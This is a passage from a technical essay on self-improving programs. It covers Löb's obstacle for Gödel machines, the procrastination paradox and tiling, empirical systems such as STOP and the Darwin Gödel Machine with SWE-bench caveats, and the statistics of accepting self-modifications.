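5. The successor therefore does at least as well as its default in every case.

A person who believes the axioms will accept step 4, but the machine has to prove it. If T′ is the same theory as T, step 4 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "action a is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for every action only if it can prove that every action is at least as good as the default. That would make the default the worst choice available, which is usually false.

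The machine could check any single proof it was given, but the difficulty comes from proofs its successor hasn't found yet. If the machine could list them all in advance, it would have little need for a better searcher. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the wider task as reasoning reliably about future versions of a system that are far more intelligent than the current one.

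A designer could add step 4 to T as an axiom about T itself, but the resulting theory would be inconsistent. When φ is "0 = 1", the axiom amounts to a claim that T is consistent, so T can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the machine could find a proof in favour of any change.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. A machine's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. With the extra axiom, it can prove that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way, the goal is met, so it may wait. The same argument works at every later step, so the machine never presses the button.

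If the machine reasons in ZFC, the ordinary set theory, it can't complete this argument, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless changes therefore also prevents this mistake. Any way around Löb's theorem has to allow the good changes while still blocking the procrastination argument.

### A chain of weaker theories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying agents in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They had a simple partial remedy. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. Each theory can then supply step 4 for the theory below it. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

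After seven such changes the machine uses T₀ and can't justify another by this argument. Starting higher would only delay this. If the machine started at T₁₀₀₀ and replaced itself once a day, it would reach T₀ in less than three years. Even a trivial change, such as a slightly faster table, would use up a theory.

Wand and Friedman's tower avoids this kind of limit because removing its bottom level leaves the same tower. Theories can't form a similar fixed point, since a consistent theory can't prove that everything it proves is true.

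Fallenstein later found a sequence in which the numbers go up instead, so the machine never runs out of theories. Each Tₙ proves that certain theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, but these theorems must have the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a program can check ψ for any particular ℓ. All the theories in the sequence are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements.

"Up to step ℓ, the table has never returned a wrong Fibonacci number" fits this form. "The machine presses the button at some step" doesn't, because no single check could refute the claim that such a step exists. Fallenstein and Soares also showed how to fit expected utility into this form if later rewards count for less and a program can compute the terms. They considered the result promising but said a satisfying solution was still an open problem.

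### Does the first proof cover all later changes?

Schmidhuber had years earlier addressed the related question of what prevents later changes from being destructive, given that the target theorem seems to concern only the first. He replied that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the later changes it leads to. In his words, all the "meta-levels" of the system "are collapsed into one".

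He is right that the target theorem accounts for every later rewrite, because its utilities run to the end of the machine's life. If the axioms are true and the machine has a target theorem, then the first change has higher expected utility than searching on, even after the effects of those rewrites. Its likely consequences therefore cannot be disastrous by comparison.

The Löbian obstacle concerns whether the machine can find such a theorem. The utilities include later rewrites, so the proof must cover them too. The obvious way is to argue that later rewrites will be good because they will also have proofs, but this argument repeats step 4. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axiom system is consistent. A person can assume this from outside the system, but the machine can't use it as a premise because its axioms don't prove it. His reply shows that a target theorem would be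 a strong guarantee, which is also why it would be hard to get.

Fallenstein and Soares applied the obstacle to Gödel machines and found a further problem on the right-hand side of the inequality. To prove that switching is better than continuing to search, the machine has to rule out that the search would lead to something better. But it can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out the absurd case in which the searcher finds a contradiction, uses it to "prove" that an arbitrary change is worth making, and happens to pick the best change possible. The machine therefore can't prove that the present change is strictly better than waiting.

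Some changes can be proved worthwhile despite both problems. Schmidhuber describes an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, but the initial solver is busy with a long preparation that earns nothing. A short proof can show that the machine should start pressing the lever at once. The proof needs no premise about the searcher's reliability, because no other course of action could earn more, whatever the searcher might find.

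The Fibonacci change is somewhere in between. If it speeds up only the solver, and the searcher would find the same changes at the same times with or without it, then the searcher's effects are the same either way and the proof can ignore them. This is hard to prove because the searcher reads the machine's own code, which now includes the new rule.

If the searcher gets the time that the change saves, the proof has to show that more searching does no harm. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because a faster searcher also reaches its next rewrite sooner. The difficulty applies even to a change that Schmidhuber thought might be easy to prove worthwhile, which makes part of the searcher twice as fast in exchange for a negligible delay. The machine could avoid the problem by giving all the saved time to the solver, but then its search for improvements would be no faster.

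Schmidhuber's remark that people, too, can do little without a proof is also less convincing here. People who use ZFC generally believe that its theorems are true, although ZFC can't prove this. They would accept the faster searcher because of that belief. A Gödel machine has no rule that lets it act on an unproved belief.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

One response is to let the machine act on high probability, but this does not automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which assigned probabilities to mathematical statements to get around Löb's theorem, suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

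Work on proof-based agents also continued for some years. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), a project led by Ramana Kumar had clarified what a prototype agent would require and built much of the infrastructure, but had not produced a finished prototype. Kumar named another possible solution, logical inductors, which are MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computing time.

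Researchers now often study this question under the name "tiling". A property tiles if agents that have it keep it when they change themselves or build successors. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall in *Understanding Trust*. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations.

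These are mathematical results about idealised agents, and a program that rewrites its code would still need a way to find good probabilities. It would also give up the proofs that are the main attraction of the Gödel machine. A proof that `fib` has no side effects covers every call, but a program that is 99.9 per cent sure of each change has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one bad change in a thousand, if the errors are independent.

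Programmers have also built self-rewriting systems that use neither proofs nor a theory of tiling. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, though it doesn't use his rule for accepting changes. The system modifies its own code, keeps the resulting versions in a growing archive, and scores each new version by running it on tasks.

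## What happens when new versions are tested instead of proved better?

A Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself. A system that tests its variants uses measured scores instead. In the simplest case, it runs the old and new programs on the same tasks and switches if

`solved(new) / tried(new) > solved(old) / tried(old)`

This rule needs no axioms, so it works for changes that nobody knows how to reason about. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a program that uses a language model to write code. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and recent ones can write working code from a description. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task. Nobody has axioms that describe these well enough for a proof, but anyone can run the program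 with and without the tool and compare the results.

Testing also avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. A machine could run its old and new proof searchers on the same hundred problems and keep the faster one. It wouldn't have to prove anything about the proofs the new searcher finds later, but it would have no guarantee about them either.

Testing checks a new version only on the chosen tasks. Suppose the tasks are fib(0) to fib(20), and the change is the rule in Black that stores past results for every procedure. The new version gets all 21 answers right and runs much faster, so it passes, even though the rule breaks `now` and `next`. A safer version that stores results only for `fib` would get the same score, so the score doesn't show which version is safer.

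### The loop

Most systems that improve themselves by testing run some form of this loop:

```
archive = [first version]
repeat:
    parent  = choose(archive)
    variant = change(parent)
    score   = run(variant, tasks)
    if acceptable(variant, score):
        add variant to archive, with its score
```

If the archive holds only one program, each accepted variant replaces its parent. The loop improves programs no matter who or what makes the changes. Breeders of plants and animals have long used a similar method. The loop becomes self-improvement when `change` is part of the program being tested, so a better program also makes better changes.

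Until recently, `change` was the weak point. Random edits to a program's text nearly always break it, and searching through all short programs takes far too long. Language models can propose edits that usually make sense and often run. In the systems below, the model sits inside a scaffold, ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. The scaffold is short and written in Python, so the model can rewrite it.

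### An improver that rewrites its own text

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built the loop around a program called an improver. An improver I takes a scoring function u, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

`s′ = I(u, s, L)`

In the experiments, the solutions are pieces of code. The first improver, or seed, is simple. It gives the model the current solution and a description of the scoring function, prompts it for several better versions, scores them and returns the best.

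An improver is also a piece of code, so it can be the solution that needs improving. For that it needs a score, and Zelikman and colleagues use its average result on a set of tasks D:

`û(I) = (1 / |D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))`

The sum runs over all the tasks in D, each with its own u and s. To score an improver, the system runs it on every task, scores the solutions it returns and takes the average. Round t of the loop is then

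`I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)`

In the first round, the seed receives its own text as the solution and û as the scoring function. It prompts the model for better improvers, scores them and returns the best one, which rewrites itself in the next round.

Each round takes a lot of computation because one search runs inside another. If an improver always tries 10 candidates and D has 5 tasks, one round scores 10 new improvers. Each of these scores 10 solutions to each of the 5 tasks, for a total of 500 solutions.

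The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits with a label. The label depends on a hidden set of positions, say the second, fifth and ninth, and is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. Some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the right labels for new strings, and guessing gets about half right. Each solution's score was its average accuracy on 20 such puzzles under a short time limit. D contained five copies of this task, because the model gives different answers each time. Zelikman and colleagues then tested the improvers on 50 puzzles that the loop had not used.

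With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61 per cent, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds, though individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the seed scored higher, at about 65 per cent, because GPT-4 more often wrote complicated solutions that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5's average then fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs (12 per cent) improved by at least 3 per cent. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. With Mixtral, an openly available model, results also got worse, but more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless, such as rewording a prompt.

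A system that tests every candidate can still get worse, because the code that picks the best candidate is part of the improver itself, and the loop always adopts whatever the last improver returns. A damaged improver can therefore pick a worse successor, and no fixed rule outside it restores the old version. GPT-3.5 sometimes produced improvers that returned their input unchanged, and those runs stopped improving.

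Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and ran it on five new tasks:

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations cheaply | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying random logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
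| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The model never saw the parity puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it is less surprising that the changes carried over to other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, so the table shows a good run, and an average run might do less well.

The improvers that GPT-4 wrote used well-known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions found so far and tries to extend each of them. Others combined earlier solutions into new ones, worked on one procedure of a program at a time, or accepted worse solutions early in the search to avoid getting stuck. One improver from round ten kept its three best solutions and switched between cautious and adventurous requests to the model, depending on which had worked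 better so far.

### An archive of agents that edit their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps one improver at a time, so a bad change affects everything after it. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps every version that still works.

The system improves coding agents, which are language models in a scaffold that lets them read, write and run code by themselves. The first agent has only two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files and can change them only by overwriting the whole file. The scaffold is a folder of Python code, so changing it is an ordinary coding task.

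Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing programs. SWE-bench contains real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. Polyglot contains shorter exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

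To make one new agent, the system

1. chooses a parent from the archive;
2. gives OpenAI's model o1 the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed, and asks for one general improvement;
3. has the parent carry out that improvement on a copy of its own code, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New);
4. runs the new agent on benchmark tasks, with Claude again for SWE-bench and OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot;
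5. adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step is a very lenient acceptance rule, since a new agent doesn't have to beat its parent or anything else. Scores matter when the system chooses parents. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

`w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)`

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has not yet tried much. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047, so the system chooses it about a tenth as often. But once the better agent has ten working children, its weight is only 0.045, slightly less than that of the weaker one. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless it has a perfect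 score.

Testing takes most of the effort, so the system tests in stages. Each new agent first tries 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140. On Polyglot, an agent must solve more than 40 per cent of the first 10 tasks to reach the larger set.

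Each run produced 80 new agents. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with about $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with the cheaper model.

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the Polyglot subset, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, where they scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent. The 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark is a better estimate than the 24-point gain on the subset, because the system had used the subset's 50 tasks to pick its best agent.

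### Which edits raised the scores

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the first one by six edits, made one after another:

1. It checks its solution and tries again if it has changed nothing or only test files.
2. It can view chosen lines of a file, not just the whole file.
3. It replaces one exact piece of text in a file and leaves the rest alone.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, it summarises the older messages and continues.
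5. It produces up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and keeps the best, with a model to help it choose.
6. It shows the model its earlier solutions and their test results before the next attempt, and asks a model to choose only when the top scores are tied.

The best Polyglot agent developed in much the same way. It gained finer editing commands, including one that undoes the last edit. It also makes up to three attempts, and before each retry it gets a report on how the earlier attempts did in the tests it ran.

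These are sensible changes that an experienced programmer might also make, and none of them alters how the model works. Zhang and colleagues scored each edit together with those before it, so the results don't show how much each would add alone. Some of the gain also comes from spending more on each task, since three attempts need more calls to the model than one. The better agents tended to cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

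How an agent carries out an idea can matter as much as the idea. Two agents in the SWE-bench run gained the ability to make finer edits. Agent 6 added options to the old command for overwriting files and scored 23.3 per cent. Agent 24 replaced that command with one that swaps an exact piece of text and scored 40.5 per cent. The comparison is a little uneven because agent 24 must have had the longer test. Its score is possible on 200 tasks but not on 60. Still, many of the later improvements descended from agent 24. Predicting this difference by proof would have meant deriving it from the text of the two commands and a description of how Claude would use them.

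### How much self-editing and the archive contribute

To find out which parts of the design matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the loop again:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
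| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the third row, the agents still improve, but the program that edits them stays fixed. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, about three fifths of the full gain on each. So a fixed program that proposes, tests and keeps changes can produce most of the improvement without self-editing, which accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points.

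Other evidence suggests that the later agents were better at editing. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made all the edits. The agent uses the same tools on its own code as on other people's, so a command that replaces one piece of text without overwriting the whole file makes both safer to edit.

But the full system also cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000 for the same number of attempts. This is partly because more of the full system's agents survived to take the longer tests. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed editor's gains levelled off quickly, which suggests that more money wouldn't have closed the gap, but they didn't run it for longer.

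The version without an archive made almost no progress, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence for keeping old agents. However, this version also ignores scores. It builds on each new agent that can still edit code, even one much worse than its parent. The last row is a fairer comparison, because the system there keeps all the scores and always edits the best agent so far. It reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, so giving weaker agents a chance added about 10 points on that benchmark and 8 on Polyglot.

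The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why this helps. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both, along with all their descendants. A Gödel machine could in principle accept such a step too, but only with a proof that later changes would make up for the lower score. Keeping an archive gives the same benefit by using some attempts on agents that look worse.

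Zhang and colleagues repeated only one of these experiments, running the full system three times on the Polyglot subset. The runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is fairly stable. They report no repeats for the reduced versions or for anything on SWE-bench, so differences of about 10 points between single runs are weaker evidence than they appear in the table.

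### Other models and other tasks

If the edits only made up for the habits of one model, they would be of little use with the next. Zhang and colleagues put different models into the first and best agents and compared the scores:

| Benchmark | Model in the agent | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
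| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes that the improvements carry over to other models. On SWE-bench they do, and the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is larger than in the original run. On Polyglot, the two Claude models gain just over one point each. Both already scored higher with the first agent than o3-mini did with the best one, so most of o3-mini's gain on Polyglot seems to come from correcting problems that the Claude models didn't have.

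Transfer between benchmarks is uneven as well. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the initial agent. SWE-bench tasks often need changes to several files in a large project, whereas Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent developing on Polyglot benefits less from tools for large projects.

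These results matter for the claim of self-improvement because the system never measures how good an agent is at improving agents. It measures coding ability, on the assumption that agents that code better are also better at improving agents. The Self-Taught Optimizer relies on a similar assumption, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver can be better at its tasks without being better at rewriting itself.

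### What the problems with SWE-bench do to the result

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, and advised other developers to do the same. It gives two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

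OpenAI's first reason is faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem report. In one task, the tests require a procedure named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair under any other name fails. The 59.4 per cent applies only to these difficult tasks, but at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are therefore faulty.

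The second reason is contamination, meaning that models have seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 recalled a repair to the login code of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. That task and three others that OpenAI uses as examples are among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used. The three models are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this doesn't prove that the older model knew the answers, but the repairs had been public for years.

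Neither problem can easily explain the whole rise from 20 to 50 per cent. The first and last agents used the same model on the same benchmark, so any repair the model remembered was available to both. But an agent with three attempts and a precise editing command has more chances to reproduce a remembered repair correctly, so some of the 30-point rise may reflect better recall rather than better problem-solving. Faulty tests also affect the search, because an agent that solves a problem correctly but fails the test gets a lower score and is chosen as a parent less often.

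The comparison between agents is thus more reliable than the scores. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model, so the loop improved a very basic agent to about the level of a good human design. The 50 per cent score is a poor guide to how often the agent would repair faults in other software, because about three quarters of the tasks come from Django and the rest from only two other projects. Models have since improved a great deal. According to OpenAI, the best score on the full benchmark had reached 80.9 per cent by February 2026, though contamination affects that figure as well.

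Results on the Polyglot benchmark offer some independent support. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because models are less likely to have trained on it, and the agent's score still doubled with o3-mini. But the gains with the Claude models were small, so this evidence is limited.

### What the systems couldn't change

Both systems rewrite code, but much of what determines their results was out of reach:

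| Part | Self-Taught Optimizer | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the language model | fixed | fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | fixed | fixed |
| Choice of the next program to edit | fixed: always the latest improver | fixed: the weighting formula |
| Source of ideas for changes | editable: the improver writes its own requests | fixed: o1, with instructions written by people |
| Choice among new versions | editable: part of the improver | fixed: any agent that can still edit code joins |
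| Code that carries out the change | editable | editable |

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, determine how it responds. Because they didn't change, neither did the model's ability to think of improvements and write code for them. A better scaffold can only make better use of that ability. Zhang and colleagues would like future agents to rewrite their own training code, but they left this out because of its cost and complexity.

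The instructions for o1 also contain a fair amount of human advice, so the system had some help in deciding what makes a good change. They include a description of how the agent's code is organised, a request for tools that work on any project and a warning against loops that might never end.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes this division mathematically. The agents' code and the archive are state that the system can change, while the model, the code projects and the feedback from tests are outside resources. If those resources stay fixed, a fixed program with access to them can simulate the entire run, including all the edits. Self-editing may help the system find good agents sooner, but it doesn't let the system compute anything that a fixed program with the same resources couldn't.

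### Successors

Later systems keep the loop and change one or more of its parts. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the information an agent gets before it edits itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit is based on one agent's attempt at one task, which isn't enough to tell whether a failure came from the agent's design or from bad luck. The new system compares what several agents did on the same tasks. If the agents that ran the tests before finishing succeeded and the others failed, running the tests first is a good candidate for the next edit. The system is named after Gregor Mendel, who worked out the rules of heredity through controlled comparisons of pea plants.

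The choice of parent can also be improved. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the results of all its descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task. Gödel Agent goes further and replaces its own procedures while they are in use, as Black programs do at level 1.

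Other designs allow changes to parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, a 2026 system whose procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* discusses Dream-RSI, which does the reverse of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Dream-RSI keeps the coding agent fixed and improves the strategy for exploring changes, testing that strategy on replays of earlier searches before using it in a real one.

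## How many tests does it take to know that a new version is better?

An agent that can solve half of all coding tasks will rarely solve exactly 100 out of 200. Its score depends partly on which tasks it gets and on chance in the language model's answers, so an acceptance rule that simply prefers the higher score will sometimes pick the worse program. If p is the agent's true success rate and n is the number of tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

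`√(p × (1 − p) / n)`

If a version has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 tasks, its score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. When two such versions are each tested on a separate set of 200 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points. Two equally good versions will therefore score at least 5 points apart about a third of the time.

How many tasks a system needs depends on how small a gain it has to detect and how often it may be wrong. A common standard is the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. At this standard, a test reports a difference between equally good versions 5 per cent of the time, and it detects a real gain of the chosen size 80 per cent of the time. If both success rates are near 50 per cent, the number of tasks for each version is about

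`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / δ²`

Here δ is the gain to detect. A difference passes the test if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the extra 0.84 gives a real gain of δ an 80 per cent chance of passing. The 0.5 is the sum of p × (1 − p) for the two versions. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 390 tasks for each version, a 5-point gain about 1,570 and a 2-point gain about 9,800.

On 200 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 per cent is thus easy to distinguish from chance, but a 2-point gain is not. At that experiment's prices, about $350 for 60 tasks, testing one version on 9,800 tasks would cost about $57,000. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and running each one twenty times would average out the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of tasks. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that treating repeated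 runs as independent underestimates the standard error.

This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test meant to find a false difference between equally good versions 5 per cent of the time will find one about a third of the time.

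Some changes have an effect so large and consistent that one run is enough. For example, the table of past results cuts fib(20) from 21,891 calls to 39 every time. The statistics matter when the effect varies from task to task, as it does for most changes to a scaffold around a language model.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

Some tasks are easy for every version and others are too hard for any, so if two versions are tested on different tasks, one may get the easier set. Running both on the same tasks removes this source of error. Only the tasks on which their results differ then count for or against the change.

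Suppose the new version solves 7.5 per cent of tasks that the old one fails, and the old one solves 2.5 per cent that the new one fails. They disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, and the gain is 5 points. If d is the share of tasks on which they disagree, the number of tasks is about

`n = 7.85 × d / δ²`

| Versions disagree on | Tasks for a 5-point gain | Tasks for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks | 1,570 | 9,800 |
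| 20% | 630 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 |

The top row matches the earlier figures because two unrelated versions that each solve half the tasks disagree on half of them. A variant usually shares its model and most of its code with its parent, so the two should disagree less often. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors. Even in the bottom row, detecting a 2-point gain takes four times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified contains.

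### Why the best variant looks better than it is

These figures are for one comparison planned in advance. A self-improving system makes many comparisons and keeps the best result. Suppose it creates 80 variants, as many as one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and each has a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent. It tests each on its own set of 200 tasks. The highest of 80 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will look

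`2.43 × 3.54 = 8.6 points`

better than it is. The system would report a score of 58.6 per cent without having improved at all. With 10 variants the error is 5.4 points, and with 1,000 it is 11.5.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is weaker when all the variants run on the same tasks, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks then affects all their scores. If every pair of the 80 variants disagrees on 10 per cent of the tasks, the error falls to about 3.8 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured a similar effect. The best score exceeded the true score by 1.5 points when a system chose among 3 candidates and by 4.0 points when it chose among 50. A method that scored candidates on data not used to choose them kept the error below 0.4 points.

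Equally good variants are the worst case, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows. If the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

`(1 − h²) × σ × κ`

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the 2.43 from above. Breeders use h² in the same way to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. If real differences and chance each have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the best of 80 variants will look about 12 points better than average but will really be about 6 points better.

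A harmful change can also pass. If a variant is really 5 points worse than its parent, and each is tested on a separate set of 200 tasks, the variant still gets the higher score 16 per cent of the time. When this happens, it looks 2.6 points better on average, by the same paper's formula.

### Fresh tasks and an error budget

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and then score it on another. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that a single fresh score for the winner is enough for an unbiased estimate. That estimate can still be imprecise, since a score from 200 fresh tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points. The tasks are also fresh only the first time they are used. If a variant narrowly fails and the system keeps adjusting and retesting it on the same tasks until it passes, those tasks have become part of the search.

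Repeated confirmation creates another problem. If a system tests 80 worthless changes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 98 per cent. A designer who knows there will be 80 tests can divide the 5 per cent by 80, but a system that keeps changing itself doesn't know how many tests it will run. It can instead spread a total error budget δ over all future tests, for example by giving test number k the level

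`α_k = δ / (k × (k + 1))`

With δ = 0.05, the levels are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.05. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. If the versions disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, confirming a 5-point gain takes about 310 tasks in the first test, 690 in the tenth and 1,110 in the hundredth.

### Tests that stop early

Many changes are obviously good or bad after a few dozen tasks. But if the system checks an ordinary statistical test after every task and accepts the change as soon as it passes, it is more likely to accept a change that only looks better by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the system checks it.

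The test works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on one task after another, ignoring tasks that both solve or both fail. On each remaining task, it bets half its stake on the new version. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The system accepts the new version when the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

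For the 5-point gain in the earlier example, the new version wins three quarters of the disagreements, and the stake reaches 20 after roughly 230 tasks. For a 2-point gain with the same amount of disagreement, it wins only 60 per cent. Bets of half the stake then lose more than they gain in the long run, so the test will usually reject the change however many tasks are available. Bets of a fifth of the stake would work but take about 1,500 tasks.

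ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small language models that revised their own instructions, using the same 40 tasks in every round. In runs where no large improvement was available, the rule "keep it if the score went up" accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 tasks, 72 to 100 per cent of those changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse. The betting test accepted less than one change per run on average. These results come from only three runs per model. The 1-in-20 limit applies to each change, not to the whole run.

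### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, combine fresh tasks, an error budget and a test of this kind to limit errors over a whole run. They define a program's utility U as its expected score on a fixed distribution of tasks. A false acceptance is any change that the system adopts even though it doesn't raise U. The system handles each change as follows:

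1. It proposes variants and may screen them on development tasks.
2. It picks one and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring method and the test.
3. It reserves the level α_k before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on newly sampled tasks and adopts the variant only if the test passes.
5. It records α_k as spent, even if the variant failed or the test was interrupted.

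By the theorem, the probability of ever accepting a useless change is at most δ. The proof is to add up the individual risks. Each useless change has at most an α_k chance of passing, and these levels add up to at most δ. The bound holds even if the tests aren't independent.

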